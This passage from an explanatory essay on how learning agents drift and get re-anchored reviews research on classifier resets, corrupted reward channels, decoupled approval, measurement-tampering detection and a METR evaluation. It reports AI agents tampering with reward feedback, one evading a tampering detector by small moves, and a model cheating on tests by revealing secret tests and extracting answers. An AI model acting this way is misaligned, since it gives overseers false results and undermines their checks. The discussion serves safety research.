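| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
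| 15 corruptions in turn | 18.0 | 43.8 | 41.8 | 46.5 |
| 12 corruptions that allow for depth | 31.5 | 42.7 | 43.6 | 45.2 |
| Long test, easy | 34.1 | 41.4 | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Long test, medium | 17.3 | 1.1 | 35.4 | 38.9 |
| Long test, hard | 1.5 | 0.2 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| Average | 20.5 | 25.8 | 35.5 | 37.9 |

Comparing ETA with RDumb shows the effect of resets most clearly. On the medium test, ETA's accuracy fell to almost zero, and resetting it raised average accuracy to 38.9 per cent. RDumb's lead over EATA was much smaller, and on the hard test it was within the variation between runs. Press and colleagues also tested nine networks. On the medium test, RDumb beat EATA by an average of 4.5 points with seven of them and trailed it by 0.25 points with the other two. On the hard test, EATA did better with four of the nine.

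Resets work here because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. On corruptions set aside for tuning, its accuracy peaked after about 200 steps, then fell more slowly than it had risen. The interval between resets mattered little as long as it wasn't too short. Accuracy was 42.1 per cent with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7 with one every 1,000, and 46.4 with one every 2,000.

These classifiers had no cue to re-anchor to, so the experiment tests only the reset. It also suits resets well, because the saved classifier learned from photographs that people had labelled, and adding fog to a photograph of a dog doesn't change the correct label. Resets suit the child's case less well, because her saved opinion of her caregiver might have been wrong when she formed it, and he might have changed since.

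### Resetting only when something looks wrong

Resets at a fixed interval happen regardless of the classifier's performance, so researchers have looked for a warning sign of collapse. Press and colleagues found that the weights grow very large during adaptation, but only after accuracy has collapsed, so a reset triggered by weight size would come too late.

In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) detect collapse by measuring how concentrated a classifier's predictions are in each batch of images, because a collapsing classifier gives the same few answers to everything. They reset layers when the concentration rises above its running average. The further it rises, the more layers they reset, starting at the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. They also pull parameters that mattered for earlier images back towards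 their earlier values.

On the hard version of the long test, a strong method called ROID scored 12.5 per cent alone, 15.4 with a full reset every 1,000 steps, and 22.2 with the new scheme. On the easy version, the new scheme raised the score only from 49.9 to 51.4. In a separate comparison on hard images, the complete scheme scored 21.4 per cent. Replacing its trigger with a fixed interval lowered this to 17.2, and resetting every layer instead of some lowered it to 16.0, so both the timing and the extent of the resets mattered.

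Fixed intervals did worst when the corruptions lasted for irregular periods. Under these conditions, resets every 1,000 steps reduced ROID's accuracy on hard images from 16.5 to 16.0 per cent, while the adaptive scheme raised it to 21.6 per cent.

*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026), a single-author preprint, triggers a full reset when prediction uncertainty moves well outside its recent range. Average accuracy on the medium test rose from 41.6 to 44.2 per cent, with most of the gain coming when the corruptions changed fastest. Partial resets, which blend the current weights with the original ones, averaged only 41.7 per cent. The preprint gives its overall gain as 2 to 3 points in one place and 3 to 5 in another, but its results table supports the lower range.

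Both triggers depend on the classifier's own predictions, and Mishra acknowledges that such signals may be unreliable, for instance if someone tampers with the images. False alarms may do little harm. In one test, Lim and colleagues made their trigger more sensitive, so that it reset a healthy classifier more often, and accuracy improved. Missed alarms are a bigger worry in the child's case. If she has been wrong about her caregiver with steady confidence for years, a trigger that responds to sudden changes will not go off.

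Another approach keeps the original classifier in use throughout. Many methods instead train a "student" network on the outputs of a "teacher" network, whose weights slowly follow the student's. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, found that this slow updating only delays collapse. At each step, the teacher's new weights are typically 99.9 per cent its old weights and 0.1 per cent the student's. The original weights then make up 37 per cent of the teacher after 1,000 steps, and less than 1 per cent after 5,000.

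When Sójka and colleagues froze the teacher, a simple version of the method scored 31.3 per cent on a sequence of corruptions repeated 20 times. It scored 7.9 per cent with the moving teacher, and a classifier that never adapted scored 18.0 per cent. But freezing the teacher can also lower the score of a method that already does well. The established method CoTTA fell from 52.8 to 35.4 per cent on the same sequence when its teacher was frozen.

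In their September 2026 comparison, the simple reset, RDumb, still had the best average over five long tests when methods learned from 64 images at a time. It scored 53.3 per cent, against 50.5 for the runner-up. With 10 images at a time, it scored 46.2, behind a method with a frozen teacher at 48.8. Sójka and colleagues didn't test either of the adaptive schemes, so the evidence that those beat fixed intervals comes mostly from the people who proposed them.

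### What a reset throws away

A reset discards what the agent has learned correctly along with its errors. Lim and colleagues measured this for ETA with a full reset every 1,000 steps on hard images. About 40 per cent of the resets made the classifier less accurate over the next ten batches, by 11.6 points on average, while the helpful ones improved it by 4.3. On average, a reset lowered accuracy by about 2 points over those batches, even though the schedule raised overall accuracy from 0.3 to 9.8 per cent.

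After a drop, the classifier took an average of 214 steps to recover, about a fifth of the time between resets. With the adaptive scheme, resets were harmful nearly as often, but the drop was only 2.5 points and recovery took 32 steps.

The child could lose much more, because her caregiver can change. Suppose her saved detector was exactly right when she saved it, and the drift of 0.1 per cycle comes from his growing colder. If she restores that detector after 50 cycles, her error will be 5, because she will lose everything she learned about the change. Without the reset, her error would be 0.3 if *s* were 0, and about 1.5 if *s* were 0.8. The reset would help only if *s* were 1, because her error without it would then be 7.5. A full reset therefore suits an agent that can't trust its own checks, provided the truth hasn't changed much.

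The saved detector may also no longer fit the representations it reads. A pattern that meant "he is pleased with me" when the child was three might now mean "he is amused". If so, restoring her old detector would make her rely on that pattern again, but the pattern would still mean "he is amused".

The image classifiers largely avoid this problem. In Lim and colleagues' main network, only about 53,000 of the 25.5 million parameters change during use, and a full reset restores all the changed ones together. Their partial resets left some adapted layers feeding into restored ones but still worked better than full resets, so a small mismatch seems tolerable. A child's ideas probably change far more than that between the ages of three and thirteen. A machine could avoid the problem by saving its original recordings and cue readings, then training a new detector on them with its current representations.

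### When the agent knows the timetable

People can prepare for a predictable check. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs some air-quality monitors every day and others every three, six or twelve days, and publishes the schedule online. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days under the six-day schedule. The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days because pollution fell briefly on monitored ones, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the rules. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

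The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) has since examined the same problem. According to Oil & Gas Watch, a news site, the office reported that soot rose by about 9 per cent when monitors on the three-day schedule were off, and by about 4 per cent when some daily monitors went down. The office warns of a risk of under-reported pollution, but says the results don't indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site.

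If the child re-anchors her detector on a fixed schedule, she could prepare for her own checks. Suppose she re-anchors every sixth day and bakes her caregiver's favourite cake on those days. If his touch reads 0.9 when there is cake and 0.2 when there isn't, her detector will settle at 0.9, although he is cold to her five days out of six. If she instead rolls a die each evening and uses that day's touch only when she rolls a six, she can't know in the morning whether that day's touch will count. If she still bakes one day in six, her detector will settle around 0.32, his true average.

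Unpredictable checks aren't always best. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, analysed how a regulator should inspect a firm that benefits from a reputation for quality. The regulator should inspect at regular intervals if it mainly wants information, and at random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment, if it mainly wants to keep the firm working hard. By analogy, an agent that would never prepare for a check could use fixed intervals to keep its information fresher, while one that might prepare should check at random and accept the uneven gaps. The analogy is loose because the regulator and the firm are separate parties with different aims, whereas the child is inspecting herself.

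The die is also easier for her to get around because she does the checking herself. She can roll again when she doesn't like the result, unless someone else rolls it for her. If she bakes every day, no schedule will show her how he behaves without cake. And if she rolls a six on an evening when his hand was cold and there was no cake, she can still explain away the cold hand by deciding that he had been carrying frozen shopping.

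## External anchoring

The child could let her grandmother roll the die. Her grandmother could also watch the visits and score the caregiver out of ten for how he treats the child. This is *external anchoring*, in which an agent re-anchors to readings that someone or something outside it has taken or vetted.

In the earlier model of drift, this changes *s*, the share of each reading that the agent's own concept supplies. The grandmother's mark doesn't depend on what the child believes, so *s* falls to 0 and the formula for the resting error becomes:

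resting *e* = *b* + *d* / *k*

The drift *d* and the update strength *k* are still the child's, but *b* is now her grandmother's bias. With *d* at 0.1 and *k* at 0.5, the child's error settles 0.2 above *b*. When the child judged the touches herself, with *s* at 0.8, it settled at 1.5. Her grandmother could therefore overrate him by nearly 1.3 points and still make the child's opinion of him more accurate.

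The bias can also go the other way. If her grandmother has never forgiven him for missing the christening and marks him a point too low, the child's error settles at −0.8, and she underrates him for as long as she relies on those marks. She can't directly measure her grandmother's bias, just as she couldn't directly measure her own.

### Corrupted reward channels

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out what an agent can learn from readings that may be false. They describe the world as a set of situations, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. A *corruption function*, *C*, turns the true reward of a situation *x* into the reward the agent observes:

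observed reward in *x* = *C*(*x*, true reward in *x*)

Where the sensor works, *C* leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, so in the shower *C* gives 1 whatever the true reward is. The fault can also lie in the choice of reward. A program learning to play a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. It lost every race but scored about 20 per cent more than a winning boat.

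Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its *regret*, the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knew the truth from the start. Their first theorem shows that if any true rewards and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose the robot's sensor shows 1 when it showers and 0 when it bakes a cake. In one world, the sensor is correct. In the mirror world, the sensor shows the opposite of the truth, so baking is worth 1 and showering is worth 0. The robot sees the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Each hour of either activity earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so over 100 hours the robot's totals in the two worlds add up to 100. If it splits its time evenly, it gets 50 in each world, and with any other split it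 gets less than 50 in one of them.

The child has the same difficulty when a touch feels cold, since the cause could be a cold man or damaged nerves. She can't tell which without assuming something about how often her sense of touch is wrong.

Assuming that false readings are rare may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues considered an agent that treats reward only as evidence, in worlds where at most two situations are corrupt. After exploring, the agent settles in the situation whose observed reward seems the best evidence of a high true reward. If that situation is corrupt, the agent stays because nothing it observes there reveals the fault. In a world with six situations, it can lose five-sixths of the reward it could have had. Treating reward as evidence removes the motive for faking it, but the agent still has only one source of evidence about each situation.

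An agent in this position can limit the damage by picking at random from all the situations whose observed reward is above some threshold, a method called *quantilisation*. If high rewards are common and at most one situation in a thousand is corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with four good squares, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt square that showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. An ordinary learner averaged a true reward of about 0.01, while the quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, with wide variation between runs.

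### Three observers, one of them wrong

An ordinary reinforcement learner finds out what a situation is worth only by being in it. Whenever the robot checks the shower, it is standing in the shower, with its sensor short-circuited. Everitt and colleagues suggest letting it learn about the shower from somewhere else, for example by asking a person in the kitchen. They prove that an agent can learn the true reward of every situation if, for each one, at least one of these conditions holds:

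1. The agent can observe its reward from a place that is known to be safe, such as the laboratory where engineers built it.
2. The agent can observe its reward from more than 2*q* places, where *q* is the largest number of places that could give false readings.

If at most one place can be faulty, *q* is 1, and three places are enough. Suppose the robot asks in the kitchen, the hall and the shower what each of the three is worth, and gets these answers:

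| Where it asks | Reward for kitchen | Reward for hall | Reward for shower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The places that aren't faulty give the true rewards, so they must agree with each other, and a single faulty place can't outvote them. With only the kitchen and the shower, the robot would have no majority if they disagreed. If two places could be faulty, they might agree on a false answer, so the robot would need five places.

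The child could ask three adults to rate the caregiver. If her grandmother and her teacher give him a 2, the neighbour gives him a 9, and at most one of them is wrong, he deserves a 2. Sensible adults rarely agree exactly, so she can take the middle mark, which would be 3 if the teacher gave him a 3 instead. With one bad judge out of three, the middle mark always falls within the range of the two good judges' marks.

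This applies the theorem beyond its intended scope. Everitt and colleagues meant it for sensor faults that depend on where the agent is, and they think errors of human judgement probably need different assumptions. Three adults who have seen the caregiver only at the school play may all make the same mistake, as thermometers filled with the same liquid can. The child can't learn from the adults' agreement whether *q* is 0 or 3.

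Everitt and colleagues recommend using several kinds of sources. Stories are useful because an agent can hear them almost anywhere and they can describe almost any situation. A supervisor can also evaluate a situation carefully once the agent is back in the laboratory. People combine such sources, learning what matters from pleasure and pain, stories, their parents' judgements and watching others.

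### Learning from what people do

Instead of asking her grandmother for a mark, the child could watch whether her grandmother lets the caregiver hold the baby. Everitt and colleagues constructed a case in which corrupted readings cause an agent that learns from people's behaviour in this way to fail. Some researchers have argued that such an agent is safe from corrupted readings, because it uses what it sees only as evidence and gains nothing by falsifying it.

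A robot and a person share two rooms. The robot can choose a room for both of them or let the person try to choose. When they are in room 2 and the robot lets the person choose, it always sees the person try to stay, yet half the time they end up in room 1. There are two explanations:

- The person prefers room 2 and tries to stay, but manages it only half the time. The robot sees this correctly.
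- The person prefers room 1 and tries to leave, but manages it only half the time. The robot misperceives what the person does in room 2.

Both explanations predict exactly what the robot observes. If the robot assigns a lower probability to misperception, it will conclude that the person prefers room 2 and keep them both there permanently. This is the worst possible outcome if the person actually prefers room 1.

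The robot sees accurately in room 1, but the person's actions there don't affect which room they end up in, so those actions reveal no preference. All the robot's evidence comes from the one place where it misperceives. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this case is much more contrived than the robot in the shower, and that agents of this kind may be less vulnerable in practice.

### Asking about a different action

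The faults discussed so far are fixed features of a place, but an agent may also cause faults by tampering with the feedback meant to correct it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to stop an agent from learning to do this.

In what Uesato and colleagues call *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. It takes one and asks its supervisor about the other. The supervisor rates the action it was asked about, taking long-term consequences into account, and the agent learns only from that rating.

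Suppose an agent can gather apples, which its supervisor rates at 1, or push a block, which its supervisor rates at 0. Pushing the block also adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. At first the agent does each half the time. If it asks about the action it has just taken, it will see 1 for gathering apples and 10 for pushing the block, so it will learn to push. If it instead chooses which action to ask about independently of the one it took, it will have pushed the block before half of the questions about each action. This adds 5 to both ratings on average, making them 6 for apples and 5 for pushing, so it will learn to gather apples.

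Uesato and colleagues proved that this protection works for two learning algorithms, provided that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. They think this condition is too strong for many real settings. The condition fails if an action raises only the ratings of questions about itself. In the example, pushing would then average 5 and apples 1, so the agent would learn to push.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stored each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the rating the agent saw was ever more than 10 away from the true one. The approval agents used two standard learning methods, Q-learning and policy gradients:

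| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

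The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so it presumably moved them by accident. The best decoupled agent tampered no more often than that. Much of the improvement came from approval alone. An agent that maximizes only its next rating gains nothing by seeking out the blocks, though it will use them if it happens to pass them.

The agent with the penalty did worst. The researchers had trained a detector to recognize tampering, and it caught every case when tested on a standard agent set aside for that purpose. But an agent that trained against the detector eventually learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46 per cent of episodes.

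The supervisor in these results was almost ideal, because its ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards. Each agent also took roughly 100 million steps to train. A human supervisor could not give nearly as many ratings, and would find it harder to rate an action the agent hadn't taken.

The child could copy the method. Suppose she is so cheerful after some visits that her grandmother marks the caregiver 2 points too high. If her grandmother marks the visit that has just ended, those visits get the extra points. If the child instead picks an old visit from her diary at random for her grandmother to mark, the extra points are spread evenly across visits. The child can then tell which visits were warmer than others, but the marks are still too high on average. That is enough for an agent choosing between actions, which needs only to compare them. But the bias still matters to the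 child, because she wants to know whether the caregiver cares about her at all.

### Learning what a faked reading looks like

Asking several observers won't help if something has altered all their answers. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies how to recognize this when all the measurements look good.

Their simplest test uses short computer programs in which a vault holds a diamond. A "robber" and a "protector" each change the vault, and the program then measures the shine and hardness of the contents and prints a description. One program replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock and rewrites the vault's code so that it still gives the right shine and the word "Diamond". All three measurements are then positive with no diamond in the vault. Roger and colleagues call this a *fake positive*, as opposed to a *real positive*,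 where the diamond is there.

The detector learns from two sets of cases. In the *trusted* set, people understand what happened well enough to rule out tampering. In the *untrusted* set, tampering has sometimes happened, but nobody knows in which cases. The diamond test has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10 per cent are fake positives and 40 per cent real positives.

A detector could fail by learning to predict whether all three measurements will be positive instead of whether the diamond is there. The trusted set can't correct this, because the two predictions have the same correct answer in every trusted case.

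One of the better methods uses failed attempts at tampering. If some measurements are positive and others negative, something has probably interfered with them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish these mixed cases from trusted ones, using the internal activity of a language model that had learned to predict the measurements. They then applied the probe to cases where every measurement was positive, hoping that successful tampering would resemble failed tampering.

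The child might do something similar if her caregiver puts on a show for visitors. On some evenings he remembers to be gentle but forgets to soften his voice. If she notices what those evenings have in common, such as the way he checks who is watching, she may recognize the show on evenings when he gets everything right.

The methods had mixed success on the four datasets:

| Task | Training examples | Fake positives | Result |
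| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 in each of eight versions | 10% of untrusted cases | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | 3,825 | 13% | The probe for interference did best, but was far from perfect |
| Texts edited according to rules | 5,313 | 2% | The same probe beat the simple methods, but fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers |
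| Programs that must pass tests | 113,560 | 5% of untrusted cases | No method beat the simple ones |

Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about the diamonds dataset, saying in one place that their methods come close to a probe trained on the true answers and in another that they don't. They also note that the last two datasets contain no cases where failed tampering leaves strong evidence behind, which may be why the methods struggled there.

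The tests also used fixed examples, so nothing in them was trying to evade detection. The agent that learned to nudge the blocks shows how much evasion could matter. And the method still needs people to decide which cases to trust. They judge only cases they understand well, where they are most likely to be right, but if they let a convincing fake into the trusted set, the detector will learn to treat it as genuine.

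### A slow process outside the learner

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the writer Gwern describes a check that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Gwern argues that many systems learn at two levels. A fast inner learner, such as a brain or a company's planning department, pursues convenient but possibly misleading signals. A slow outer process, such as natural selection or bankruptcy, eventually removes learners that have gone too far wrong. Gwern's examples include pain in humans.

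One example is a set of 30 programs that learned to play capture the flag in teams. During matches, each program learned from points it gave itself for achievements such as taking flags. These points came often, but a program could collect many and still lose. After each set of matches, the researchers replaced weak programs with altered copies of stronger ones, judging strength only by who won. This also changed how many points a program gave itself for each achievement, so winning gradually shaped what the programs learned to pursue.

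They would have learned very slowly from wins and losses alone. Gwern compares this to running a company and hearing only whether it has gone bankrupt. That one bit of information covers perhaps billions of decisions and doesn't show which were mistakes. In one comparison Gwern cites, an evolutionary method needed three to ten times as much video game play as methods that traced the game's result back to a network's individual parameters.

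The model of drift shows why an agent might want both levels. Suppose the grandmother visits only once every ten cycles, and her marks have a bias of 0.1. If the child never corrects her detector between visits, her error will settle into a pattern of rising from 1.2 to 2.1 before each visit. That is mostly worse than the steady 1.5 she reached by judging the touches herself. If she judges the touches herself and also uses her grandmother's marks, her error will move between about 0.76 and 1.21. Her own readings are poor, but they slow the drift between her grandmother's visits.

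The harshest outer processes do little for the individual. Bankruptcy removes a badly run company without improving it, and natural selection improves later generations but not the animal that dies. Gwern adds that companies don't copy themselves reliably, so much of what a successful one has learned is lost. These processes would be too late for a child who trusts a dangerous man, because the child needs to learn that he is dangerous before the worst happens.

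An outer process also corrects only the errors that affect it. Gwern contrasts farming with traditional medicine. Harvests give farmers regular feedback on the methods they depend on for food, so those methods become fairly good. Most traditional remedies don't work, in Gwern's view, but they survive because a useless remedy rarely wipes out a whole society. The child's belief that her caregiver secretly loves her could survive for the same reason, if it never obviously harms her.

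Pain gives feedback sooner than death or bankruptcy, but it isn't entirely independent of the learner. In the heat experiments, expectations accounted for about a fifth of the pain people reported, whereas a company's bank balance doesn't rise because its directors are optimistic.

### Scoring a model that cheats

A person or organization that takes readings for an agent must still decide which ones are genuine. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests AI models, had this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

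The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one case it hid code in its draft answers that would reveal the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimated time horizon depended on how it scored those attempts:

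| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same model behaviour. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding it left METR without any data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

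METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged the model's abilities from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of the best existing ones. This was reasonable, but it resembles the child interpreting a strange reading in light of what she already believes. METR had two safeguards that she lacks. Its rule of counting cheating as failure was already standard, and it published the results of the alternatives so that others could see how much the rule mattered.

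All three estimates also depend on METR having noticed the cheating. METR was reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR says it may become more worried if later models show far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A well-behaved model and one that hides its cheating could produce the same clean record. METR thinks that telling them apart would take deep access to a company's internal systems, which testers don't usually get before a release.

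### When the agent influences its reader

An agent can also change the person who is supposed to correct it. Uesato and colleagues imagine a digital assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns to raise the score. The assistant might become more useful, or it might gradually make the user's preferences easier to satisfy. In the second case, the user would still answer sincerely, but the assistant would have influenced the answers it learns from.

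In the model of drift, this raises *s* again. Suppose the child's grandmother moves away and learns about the caregiver mostly from the child's phone calls. If the child's opinion makes up 0.6 of the grandmother's mark, with the other numbers as before, the child's error will settle at 0.75 instead of 0.3. If it makes up 0.9, the child's error will settle at 3, twice what it was when she judged the touches herself. The child may also be more confident than before, because she thinks she has a second opinion.

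Adding more people doesn't help if she influences them too. If two of the three adults know the caregiver only from her stories, the majority will repeat her own opinion. The theorem about observers holds only if the number who are wrong stays within a limit, and an agent that can mislead observers may push the number past it. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when an agent's actions can affect the corruption.

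An outside reader may also depend on someone with an interest in the result. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and information about incidents inside the company, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

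The grandmother could reduce the child's influence by visiting unannounced and choosing for herself what to look at. She would then see things the child has left out of their phone calls.

### Letting the verdict through

Even an accurate and independent verdict has no effect unless the agent lets it change the detector. If the child's grandmother rates the caregiver at 2, the child can decide that her grandmother has always been jealous of him, and the rating becomes one more reading for the child to judge. If the child rates him at 8, the three-point gate from the earlier example will reject her grandmother's rating every time.

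Engineers can take this choice away from a machine by using the outside verdicts as training labels, so that each verdict changes the detector regardless of the machine's own assessment. In contrast, the models in Howe and Carroll's experiments received their principles as text to reason about, and could interpret that text in a convenient way.

But a label determines only what the detector should output for that case, and the detector may learn the wrong rule from it. In the vault, a detector could learn to predict the measurements instead of whether the diamond was there. A detector trained on the grandmother's marks could likewise learn to predict what she would say instead of whether the caregiver is fond of the child. Uesato and colleagues similarly ask whether an agent trained with their method might still tamper in new situations after checks have kept it from doing so in training.

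More marks from the same person won't necessarily fix this. If the child's grandmother is always charmed when he brings flowers, and gives him higher marks for it, the child's detector will learn to treat flowers as a sign of affection, and every later mark from her will confirm it.
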